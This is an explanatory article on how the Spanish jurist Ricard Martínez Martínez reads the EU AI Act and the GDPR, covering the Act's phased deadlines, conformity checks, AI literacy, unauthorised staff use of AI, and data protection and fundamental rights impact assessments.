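# Ricard Martínez Martínez on the EU AI Act and the GDPR

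## Who Ricard Martínez is and which laws he comments on

Ricard Martínez Martínez is a Spanish jurist who teaches constitutional law at the Universitat de València and writes on data protection and artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work concerns two EU regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, or RGPD in Spanish) governs the use of information about people. The AI Act (RIA in Spanish) governs AI systems that companies place on the European market or that organisations use there. Martínez specialised in data protection, and worked at the Spanish authority that enforces it, before the EU had a general law on AI.

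### Career and present posts

Martínez wrote his doctoral thesis at the Universitat de València on the fundamental right to data protection. It won the university's special doctoral prize, according to the biographical note to his article *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?* (2023). Data protection is part of constitutional law because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives it its own article, separate from the right to private life. One of his monographs is a critical study of "informational self-determination", the idea that people should decide who may know what about them. Another is about information technology, the police and the Constitution.

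The University of Valencia's undated profile, *Director of the Chair*, says he headed the studies area of the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), Spain's data protection agency. It also lists him as president of the Asociación Profesional Española de Privacidad, an association of privacy professionals, but he no longer held that post by 2023, according to the 2023 note.

Martínez was also one of five rapporteurs of Spain's Digital Rights Charter, which the government published in July 2021. The charter describes how existing rights apply online and does not create new fundamental rights. *Ricard Martínez Martínez*, a biography on the website of the Brussels research group LSTS, also lists him as a member of the Valencian regional government's panel of experts on data and AI.

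A post that Martínez signed in September 2025 lists him as director of the University of Valencia's Chair of Privacy and Digital Transformation and professor in its Department of Constitutional Law. Both titles can mislead English readers, because *profesor* covers every rank of Spanish university teacher and the chair is a programme of events, training and publication, not a professorship. The university's English profile lists him as a full-time lecturer with a doctorate. The University of Valencia's *Privacy and Digital Transformation Chair Microsoft-UV* (2017) announced that the chair would be presented on 16 February 2017. The university's *Chair for Privacy and Digital Transformation Microsoft-UV* states that the chair aims to promote privacy as an engine of digital transformation.

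The chair is linked to Microsoft, as its name shows. In a brochure, the University of Valencia describes its chairs as broad academic collaborations with one or more companies or institutions. That makes Microsoft the corporate partner, but it does not establish how much of the chair's budget, if any, the company pays. The link is relevant because Martínez is a sharp critic of large technology companies. His 2023 article attacks the business model of Google, Facebook and Amazon. It does not mention Microsoft, but it extends the criticism to ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, which has Microsoft as one of its main investors.

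Much of his applied work is in health research, so he writes about compliance partly from experience of arranging it. Both laws matter in this field because developers need large collections of patient data to train medical AI, and those data are among the most closely protected. He has taken part in European projects such as BigMedilytics and Chaimeleon. A project by the foundation Fundación 29 that drew on his research won a good-practice award in 2021 from the AEPD, his former employer. He has also worked on a European infrastructure for cancer imaging, which he described in an interview published in January 2025 as a partnership of 76 organisations in 14 countries. The partners planned to gather 25 million images with the associated clinical information.

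### His texts on AI

His most scholarly text on the subject, *Designing artificial intelligence. Challenges and strategies for achieving regulatory compliance* (2019), predates the AI Act by five years. The law journal *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic* accepted it in May 2019 after two blind reviews, almost two years before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The article is evidence of what Martínez wanted from a law on AI, but not of how he interprets the Act that Parliament and the Council passed.

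The article opens with a story from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a company's secret AI brings the world peace and prosperity by buying up media and promoting suitable politicians. Martínez asks whether such an order, however benign, would be compatible with human dignity and freedom. He then lists how AI might help or harm a dozen rights and public interests. For due process, the benefit is software that can work through the documents of a complex corruption case, and the harm is systems that steer litigants towards favourable courts. He calls the list a small mental experiment and admits that its division into good and bad is somewhat Manichaean. The second half explains compliance by design, his method of building legal requirements into a technology from the start.

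A shorter piece from the same month on the University of Valencia chair's blog is about data protection and AI as a possible economic opportunity for the Valencian region.

*Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?* is an opinion article by Martínez, published in the Spanish policy outlet *Agenda Pública* on 12 April 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. He wrote it in response to the open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in giant AI experiments. He argues that the letter would have been unnecessary if companies and public authorities had made sure that technology complied with existing law. He contrasts AI with genetics, where ethical review of research and the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, set limits early. He ends by calling for national and international legislation because he thinks neither a moratorium nor self-restraint will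 be enough.

His comments on the finished Act appeared mainly on datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open data portal. The first, which datos.gob.es (2025) published on 28 January, is a podcast interview with him and the computational linguist Carmen Torrijos. The introduction places the Act's entry into force "this year", so the conversation probably took place in late 2024. His language is looser in the interview than in his written work, and he talks most freely there about small companies and the authorities.

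Two signed posts followed on datos.gob.es. The first, published on 7 May, concerns staff who use AI tools without their employer's approval, and the training that the Act requires (datos.gob.es, 2025). The second, published on 22 September, sets out what an organisation should do before it adopts an AI tool (datos.gob.es, 2025). A further post on the site explains the Data Governance Act, an EU regulation on data sharing, and treats the AI Act as part of the same legislative programme. These posts give practical guidance to general readers. The September and data governance posts carry a notice that the views are the author's alone, so neither counts as official Spanish guidance.

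All these texts came out before the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so the articles Martínez quotes and the deadlines he anticipates may have changed since.

### The two laws and their actors

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 and protects individuals whose personal data is processed. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name or a mammogram that a hospital can trace back to a patient. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. It must also collect data for specified purposes, keep no more than those purposes require, and be able to demonstrate that it complies. Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and political opinions. These rules apply to any technology, so an AI system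 that processes personal data comes under the GDPR even if it poses little risk under the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact apart from two narrow exceptions.

The AI Act is largely a law about products. Its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. It therefore covers even systems that use no personal data, such as software that controls a machine.

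Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also covers providers established outside the Union. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If a hospital buys diagnostic software, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital will usually also be the controller of its patients' data under the GDPR, so both laws apply to it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. English versions of Martínez's posts sometimes translate the Spanish term for deployer, *responsable del despliegue*,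 as "deployment controller", which is easy to confuse with the GDPR's "controller".

The Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risk. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems are lawful under strict conditions. One group consists of AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs third-party assessment (Annex I). The other is AI for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing (Annex III). Article 50 imposes transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content. Most remaining systems face few specific obligations. General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the base for other products, have separate rules, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. Martínez compares the scheme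 to the rules that a car must meet before sale.

His commentary repeatedly mentions two Spanish bodies, the AEPD and AESIA. The AEPD is the national authority that enforces the GDPR. AESIA, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial, is the state agency Spain set up to carry out the supervisory tasks that EU AI law gives to member states, according to the royal decree in the official gazette (BOE, 2023).

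### When the AI Act's duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The largest stage, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, was due to apply on 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards providers would need to prove compliance were not ready, and several member states had yet to set up their authorities. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

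| Date | What applies from that date | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions (Article 5) and AI literacy (Article 4) | Same date; new wording for Article 4 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | None on the date |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50) | Same date for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 | New bans; four extra months for marking |
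| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, in operation | One year later |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III | Sixteen months later |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex I | One year later |

In December 2026, a Spanish company that screens job applicants with AI must comply with the Act's prohibitions, its AI literacy duty and the whole of the GDPR. The Act's specific duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight by competent staff, will not apply to the company for another year. The same delay applies to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires of public bodies and some private deployers. Much of what Martínez recommends on these points is therefore preparation for future duties, unless the GDPR already requires it.

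A high-risk system that reached the market before its deadline must meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The 2030 date was already in the Act of 2024, and the amended Article 111(2) applies it only to these older systems. A public body that starts using a newly marketed recruitment system in 2028 therefore cannot wait until 2030. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, instead presents the date as a postponement from August 2026 for public-sector systems in general.

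The Omnibus also changed the substance of some duties Martínez has written about. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A new Article 4a lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Deployers that have already carried out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR may now refer to it or include parts of it in their fundamental rights assessment.

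The Commission's November 2025 package included separate proposals to amend the GDPR. One would clarify when a company may rely on its "legitimate interest" to train AI models on personal data. The proposals were still under negotiation in August 2026, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

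## How he reads the AI Act: prohibitions, product rules and the duties of users

Martínez supports regulation because he thinks AI developers are repeating the history of social media. He told datos.gob.es in the January 2025 interview that companies let the public use their tools for free because they are competing for data and users are doing their work for them. He presents the AI Act as the EU's attempt to apply what it learned from social media.

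In his 2023 article, Martínez traces the AI race to the decades companies spent analysing people's searches, emails, "likes" and corrected dictation in the name of a better user experience. That data fed today's AI, and the business built on it gave a few firms the cloud infrastructure to run it. Those firms can now easily afford to comply with the law because they grew rich while the rules were weak. Martínez does not expect individual choice to correct the imbalance, and he calls the GDPR's explicit consent "absolutely ineffective". He cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 32 significant machine learning models from industry in 2022 and three from universities. Most development is therefore not reviewed by the ethics committees that oversee academic research.

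This history explains his objection to the 2023 open letter on pausing AI experiments. Martínez thinks the signatories recognised a risk and panicked. He wanted developers to comply with existing law and to use risk-based design, which means identifying possible harms early and building the product to avoid them. He names the rules on clinical trials and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention as models for new legislation. Both allow self-regulation but back it with independent authorities.

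His criticism is only partly fair. The letter also asked for new regulators, audits and liability rules, which is close to what he wanted. He argues that such an urgent call for a pause can only mean that laboratories were testing or releasing products that violate fundamental rights. But the signatories said they feared systems that even their makers could not predict or control, and full compliance with the GDPR would not have removed that fear.

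### Red lines and product rules

Martínez divides the Act into two parts. The first bans AI that endangers democracy or the rule of law, or that seriously infringes fundamental rights. The second treats AI as a product that, like a car, may be sold once it meets its specifications.

The division is a good guide to the Act's structure, but his red lines are broader than the law. Article 5 prohibits specific practices, not all AI that threatens democracy. Martínez lists the original eight in his September 2025 post on datos.gob.es, including emotion recognition at work and in schools and crime prediction based solely on a person's profile. AI intended to influence how people vote appears in Annex III, so it is high-risk but lawful. He also writes that the EU will not allow AI that could create "systemic risks" to democracy. In the Act, "systemic risk" is a technical term for dangers arising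 from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers may sell such models if they meet additional duties, under the direct control of the European Commission, as he correctly notes in the interview.

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 has also made his two parts harder to separate. One of its two new prohibitions concerns AI that produces intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling either a system intended for that purpose or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. An authority therefore has to examine the product's design to apply the prohibition.

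Martínez says that the Act lets researchers do almost whatever they want until they bring a technology to market. The Act's text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts research and testing before that point, but not tests in real-world conditions. Other EU law also still applies, so a hospital that trains an experimental model on patient records remains subject to the GDPR.

### A high-risk system from classification to monitoring

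In the interview, Martínez describes the steps a high-risk system goes through, and most of his description matches the Act. The company classifies the risk, follows a standardised design process and documents its work. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, then verifies the technology. The system receives a CE mark, and monitoring continues after sale.

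*Classification.* Martínez speaks of low, medium and high risk, but the Act has no "medium" category. Some systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III are not high-risk because they perform only a narrow procedural task or otherwise pose no significant risk. The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category for products. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Classification remains difficult, so the Commission has drafted guidelines on it, which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

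*Design and documentation.* Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, write instructions and make human oversight possible. They must also prepare technical documentation, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. If providers follow harmonised European standards, authorities will presume that they comply, but they may use other methods. The Act therefore does not impose one standard design process, although Martínez's phrase suggests that it does.

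*Conformity check.* Here Martínez's account is wrong for a large share of high-risk systems. He says that a provider will need a notified body. Under Article 43, the answer depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
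| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The body that the product's own legislation requires, usually a notified body |

His description fits medical AI, the field he knows best, but not the software companies use to rank job applicants. The comparison with cars has the same weakness, because a public authority must approve a car model before the manufacturer can sell it. Cars also come under a separate part of Annex I, and very little of the AI Act applies directly to the products covered there.

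In the September post he refers to a CE marking "issued by a notified body", but the Act defines the marking as the provider's own indication that the system conforms. Where a notified body takes part, it issues a certificate, and the provider then signs a declaration and affixes the mark. Martínez advises organisations, mainly for lower-risk systems, to study the vendor's information on reliability and conditions of use before they sign a contract. This advice is just as useful for high-risk recruitment software, because the vendor itself declares that the software conforms.

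After selling a system, the provider must collect information on how it performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Martínez emphasises contingency plans that let an organisation shut a system down, return to an earlier version or hand control to a person. The Act places most of the technical work on the provider, but the deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

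### Duties he extends to every system

The advice in the September post applies "regardless of the level of risk". Martínez says that he is drawing good practice from the Act, and that the data governance rules he recommends to everyone bind only high-risk systems. Readers can still lose track of which recommendations are legal requirements.

He first advises organisations to establish what they need before installing a language model, and not to buy one because others have. The Act places no such general duty on deployers, but Article 25 gives them a good reason to follow the advice. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer could take on those duties by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

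His second principle, "do no harm", goes further than the prohibitions. He argues that nobody may use AI intending to cause harm, knowing that harm could result, or for an unlawful purpose. The condition about knowing is too strict if taken literally, because hospitals know that diagnostic software will sometimes miss a tumour, and Article 9 allows high-risk systems to carry a residual risk that the provider judges acceptable. The condition is sensible as a principle of caution, but it is Martínez's own and not a rule of the Act.

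He summarises Article 10 on data governance, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine where their data comes from, how they prepare it, what it is supposed to measure, and what gaps or biases it contains. He writes that the data sets "shall be error-free and complete". The Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", which is important for anyone who works with medical records.

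He then applies the same idea to customers. A vendor can deliver a sound product but cannot control the outdated or inconsistent data that a client feeds into it, or make up for a client that has never complied properly with the GDPR. The legal basis is Article 26(4), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. For other systems, this is practical advice, backed by the GDPR where the data is personal.

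On security, Martínez recommends a risk analysis before any deployment and mentions the corruption of data sets as a danger specific to AI. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against attacks that corrupt data sets. A deployer of a low-risk tool has no equivalent duty under the AI Act, although the GDPR requires adequate security for any personal data.

Human oversight is the principle he states most firmly. In his May 2025 post on datos.gob.es, he writes that "the human always decides". In his view, staff must be able to disagree with the machine, and employers must protect those who do so or report a fault. His position is close to Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary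 competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires a person to take every decision, and Martínez accepts this in his September post, which discusses highly automated processes in which managers have to notice an incident and intervene. Lorenzo Cotino, president of the AEPD, goes further. He expects that organisations will have to automate much of the supervision itself because of the scale of the work, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control*. Martínez's slogan is therefore best read as a rule that the organisation is responsible for the outcome whether or not a person approved each step.

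Article 26 contains other duties that he leaves out of the two posts. Deployers of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

### AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

Martínez considers Article 4 a key provision that most readers will overlook. He sees training as the way the Act's values reach the people who build, sell and use AI. In the interview he says that Article 4 covers everyone in the value chain, including importers, but its text names only providers, deployers, and the staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

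Martínez contrasts the AI Act's obligation to train staff with the GDPR, which mentions staff training among the data protection officer's tasks but otherwise leaves the need for it implicit. In his experience, many organisations therefore offer no training, make it voluntary or just have new employees sign a list of security obligations. He wrote in May 2025 that the obligation to train under the AI Act is "non-negotiable and imperative".

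Four months later he reproduced Article 4 in full because he found it so precise. The Omnibus has since replaced that text, which required a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, with a softer duty to support the development of literacy. According to the recital explaining the change, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

The Omnibus weakened Article 4, but less than some summaries suggest. The old wording already asked only for an organisation's best efforts, so *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, by the software vendor MuchSkills, overstates the change when it describes a move from an obligation of result to one of effort. The Omnibus removed the "sufficient level" against which an authority could have measured those efforts. The duty itself survived. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an "obligation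 of means" rather than a purely voluntary scheme, and *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, also describes it as mandatory.

Martínez's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. An employer that does nothing still breaks the law, but one that offers suitable training does not break it merely because some employees learn little. His remark about very high fines needs qualifying, because his example is a breach of Article 26(2), the rule on competent oversight of high-risk systems. MuchSkills points out that Article 99, which sets out the Act's penalties, does not list Article 4. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so the stricter training requirement remains, but it covers only people who oversee high-risk systems and does not yet apply.

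Much of his advice on training goes beyond both articles. He would start with senior management, because employees will not take a subject seriously if their leaders ignore it. He would include all staff, even at extra cost, because some may already be using AI even though the organisation never meant them to. He would also adapt the content for IT specialists, compliance officers and the people who buy software.

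### Employees who bring their own AI

The May post deals with "bring your own AI", in which an employee opens a private account with a service such as ChatGPT and uses it for work. The employee may upload confidential documents without the employer's knowledge. The English version of the post mistakenly calls ChatGPT "open source", but the relevant point is that anyone can sign up. Martínez adds that the provider "obviously assumes no legal responsibility". That may describe its position towards an employer with which it has no contract, but the provider still has its own duties under the GDPR and the AI Act.

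To show how common the practice is, he writes that 78% of workers in Spain use their own AI tools, and 80% in medium-sized companies. He credits the *2024 Work Trend Index*, by Microsoft and LinkedIn, and reports from T-Systems and InfoJobs, but his table of references lists only the index. Both numbers match the index's worldwide results, from an early 2024 survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries. In the index, 78% is the share of *AI users* who bring their own tools to work, and 80% is the figure for small and medium-sized companies combined. His post also reports that only 32% of workers use AI in their daily work, which is another reason not to treat the 78% as a figure for the Spanish workforce.

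His figures on companies are more reliable. He cites Eurostat data showing that 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, and 41% of large ones. The Spanish figure was 11.4%, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El 78% de los trabajadores demanda formación en tecnologías digitales* (2025). The 78% in the title is the share of workers who want training in digital technologies. Surveys of companies and of workers measure different things, so the gap between their results is not a measure of unauthorised AI use. But the surveys do make it plausible that many employees started using AI before their employers had a policy on it.

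Martínez blames both employees and the way companies market these tools. He argues that free access gives providers information to reuse and creates habits that later help sell the product, as it did for social networks. He wants management to ask whether the data protection or security officer has reported on the practice, whether anyone has authorised it and whether staff have received written rules. An organisation that does not use AI, he says, should issue precise instructions prohibiting it. If an organisation has bought a tool and employees use it for other purposes, he relies on security measures and training.

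A ban is hard to enforce on private phones. The AEPD's *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos*, the agency's policy for its own staff, instead promotes the safe use of AI wherever possible and sets out procedures for approving each new use and handling incidents. Employees who have an approved tool have less reason to look for their own.

### The junior doctor and the employer's liability

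Martínez illustrates the danger with a hospital case that he calls, with some irony, far-fetched. A resident doctor on duty is reluctant to wake the senior physician every 15 minutes, and has discovered that doctors in another country use language models for differential diagnosis (working out which of several illnesses explains a patient's symptoms). The resident signs up for one of these tools, which nobody has approved for that use in Spain, and acts on its suggestions without yet having the skill to judge them, which could easily harm a patient.

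The AI Act gives only part of the answer. The doctor is working, so the exception for personal use does not apply. Whether the hospital is the deployer is less clear, because the Act defines a deployer as whoever uses the system "under its authority", and the hospital authorised nothing. If the manufacturer sells the tool for diagnosis, EU medical device law already applies and will generally require assessment by a notified body. A general chatbot that its provider never intended for diagnosis may fall outside those rules, which would leave the safeguards to the doctor and the hospital.

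Martínez raises *culpa in vigilando*, liability for failing to supervise someone who then causes harm. He does not cite a provision, but the usual one in Spanish private law is Article 1903 of the Civil Code. Under it, employers are liable for damage their employees cause at work unless they prove they took all due care to prevent it. A private clinic that knew its residents were consulting chatbots and did nothing would struggle to prove that. In a public hospital, where most Spanish residents train, the patient would claim against the health administration under separate rules, and would normally have to show that the care fell below professional standards, but not that a particular superior had supervised badly.

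The example is stronger because it involves a first-year resident. Spanish rules on specialist training require a senior doctor to be physically present to supervise first-year residents, and allow more independence later. If the resident was diagnosing patients alone, the hospital had failed to supervise them properly before the language model played any part.

The case is also easier than many that involve AI. Quesada Páez (2026) argues in *La atribución de responsabilidad civil por actos de sistemas autónomos de inteligencia* that autonomous systems strain the traditional fault rule in Article 1902 of the Civil Code because they can cause damage without direct human conduct, through opaque decisions with many contributing causes. Here a person chose the tool and acted on its answer, so a court has human conduct to judge. The court would still have to decide whether a careful doctor without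 the tool would have made the same mistake.

Martínez goes too far when he writes that the organisation using AI will "always" be responsible for the consequences, whatever guarantees came with the product. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), the Spanish text of the original Act, preserves existing rights to compensation, including those against manufacturers of defective products. A new EU directive on liability for products marketed after 9 December 2026 expressly includes software. A hospital and a software company may therefore both be liable for the same injury.

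He advises defining what each tool is for, giving every user a clear role, documenting decisions and training staff. A private employer would naturally also use those records as evidence of due care under Article 1903, although Spanish courts have applied that defence strictly. A circular banning chatbots would be weak evidence if managers knew that staff ignored it.

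## How he connects the AI Act to the GDPR: compliance by design and impact assessments

Martínez Martínez advises organisations to put their data protection in order before they adopt AI. This advice goes back to his 2019 article, which predates the AI Act. He argues there that existing legal rules bind AI developers, and that data protection law provides a method for complying with those rules.

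He rejects the idea that older laws belong to an analogue world and cannot apply to new technology. He also thinks the EU is too slow when it writes separate rules for each invention, first for computers, then for the internet, then for social networks. New laws may still be necessary, but developers must comply with the old ones in the meantime.

His example is photo tagging on social networks, which at first let users tag anyone in a photo and only later let people block the tags. Martínez argues that the Spanish Constitution and a 1982 law already protected people's control over their own image, so he does not credit newer data protection rules for the change. A developer who had checked the older laws would have included the blocking function in the first test version.

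The example is persuasive because the right to one's own image leads directly to a design feature. Other old rights can also bind AI but give developers less guidance. The right to equality rules out a discriminatory recruitment tool, but it does not specify how to test for discrimination or what difference in error rates is acceptable.

Martínez looks for the missing method in three GDPR procedures: risk analysis, the data protection impact assessment, and data protection by design and by default. He admits that data protection law is not known for encouraging innovation, but blames the authorities' approach more than the legislation. He calls these procedures both useful and mandatory, though they are mandatory only for projects that process personal data. Even then, the design duty in Article 25 binds the controller, while a recital only encourages software makers to follow it. The AI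 Act later closed much of this gap by placing design duties on providers of high-risk systems.

### Compliance by design, stage by stage

Martínez takes his stages from a 2018 guide to software development by Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The stages are training, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. The process is a loop, so what a team learns during maintenance feeds into the next version.

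In the training stage, the team learns which ethical values and fundamental rights the project could affect. Martínez wants a general respect for the law within the organisation and experts in law and ethics on the project from the start, but he does not want to turn programmers into lawyers. The AI Act's literacy duty focuses instead on understanding AI systems.

The team then sets the requirements. It identifies the law that applies to the sector where the AI will be used, so developers of a diagnostic tool would begin with health law as well as data protection law. It also analyses what could go wrong and decides how to prevent it. Article 9 of the AI Act later required a similar analysis from providers of high-risk systems, who must repeat it throughout the system's life.

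In the design stage, Martínez carries the principles of Article 5 of the GDPR over to AI:

| GDPR principle | How Martínez applies it to AI | Closest AI Act rule for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Never program a model knowing that it breaks the law | No general equivalent; Article 5 bans specific practices |
| Fairness and transparency | Document the project so that others can monitor and audit the algorithm | Technical documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13) |
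| Data minimisation | Match the amount and type of data to the purpose | None; Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data |
| Accuracy | Use reliable data | Data quality (Article 10) |
| Security | Treat computer, technical and operational security as indispensable | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |

The principles do not all transfer equally well. Data minimisation limits developers to collecting the data their purpose requires, but they may need to know people's ethnic origin to test for ethnic bias. Martínez says little about purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation must not reuse data for an incompatible purpose. This is a serious gap for AI, because developers often train models on data collected for another purpose.

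Programmers change their approach during coding and testing as they discover problems and new possibilities, so a lawyer who examines only the finished product arrives too late. Martínez wants permanent legal support, both to check each task and to make sure the product itself is lawful. He does not think a product is acceptable if its developers broke the law to make it.

Here his method goes further than the AI Act, which broadly exempts research and testing. His method is closer to the GDPR, which already applies to a prototype trained on personal data.

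After release, the legal team studies errors and incidents, improves the compliance measures and reviews each new version. The AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale (Article 72) has a similar aim.

Martínez's method resembles the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but both draw on established product safety and risk management practice, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced the Act. They differ mainly in external oversight. Under his method, the organisation largely checks itself, whereas the Act adds market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, notified bodies. He also recommends his method for every AI project, not only for high-risk systems.

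### Risk scores and the data protection impact assessment

For the risk analysis, Martínez reproduces a matrix that he credits to the AEPD. The team rates how likely a harm is, from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely), and how severe it would be, from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (significantly serious). It then multiplies the two:

risk = likelihood × severity

Scores run from 1 to 16, and the matrix sorts them into four levels, from low to very high. The team adopts safeguards until the risk is tolerable. Martínez thinks lawyers should demand zero risk only where the harm to people's rights would be unacceptable.

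For the most serious risks, he turns to the data protection impact assessment, which he calls an "aggravated risk analysis". He expects most AI projects that use personal data to need one, and gives marketing profiles, bank scoring and insurance as examples. The team should use its conclusions to decide whether to abandon the product or change it.

His label captures only part of Article 35 of the GDPR. The assessment must describe the processing, examine the risks and set out safeguards, and also consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An organisation can reduce every risk and still fail this test if it could have achieved the same result with less data. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

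A hypothetical council wants to use AI to decide who qualifies for emergency rent support. The example is not from Martínez, and its numbers are illustrative. The council receives 2,000 applications a year, and the system recommends approving or refusing each one based on income, household and health data.

| Possible harm | Score before | Safeguards | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council refuses an eligible family because its income records are out of date | 3 × 4 = 12 | Applicants can correct their data; a caseworker examines every proposed refusal; families receive provisional support during an appeal | 2 × 3 = 6 |
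| The council wrongly refuses recent migrants more often than other applicants | 3 × 4 = 12 | The council stops using length of local residence as a factor and compares error rates between groups | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| An employee leaks health data | 2 × 3 = 6 | The council limits access and deletes data it no longer needs | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The table shows the council what each safeguard does. The caseworker makes a wrongful refusal less likely, and provisional support makes it less damaging. The table also shows that the second risk remains higher than the others, so the council can concentrate its efforts there.

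But the scores look more precise than they are. A very likely but irrelevant harm scores 4 × 1 = 4, and so does an unlikely harm that would ruin someone's life. The numbers only put the levels in order, so a score of 12 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 6.

The scores also don't reflect how many people are harmed. If the system still leads to wrongful refusals for 3% of applicants after the safeguards, that is 60 households a year in this council and six in a town with 200 applications, but both councils could record the same score. The result also depends on who assigns the ratings, and that person may work for the department that wants to buy the system.

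A low score cannot make an unlawful decision lawful either. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *RGPD vs. RIA*, Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión (2024), then law students on placement at the Catalan data protection authority, apply this restriction to high-risk AI. Such a system may make these decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The rule would probably still apply to the council if a caseworker approved every recommendation without examining it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily.

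### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act adds a second assessment. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry it out if they use a high-risk system from Annex III, except in critical infrastructure. So must organisations that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not normally have to, even though its system is high-risk.

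Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, and for what purpose
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, but it must update any information that is no longer correct.

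The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment overlaps heavily with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión concluded that all 25 types of system in Annex III could process personal data. Where the GDPR requires an assessment, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions in it. The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 then builds on that assessment.

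The council could therefore reuse its analysis of wrongful refusals and leaks. It would need to add details such as the period of use, the oversight arrangements and the complaints procedure. It would also have to consider people other than the applicants whose data it processes, such as children who would lose their home after a refusal.

The council cannot wait until Article 27 of the AI Act applies in December 2027 to examine the risks, because the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment.

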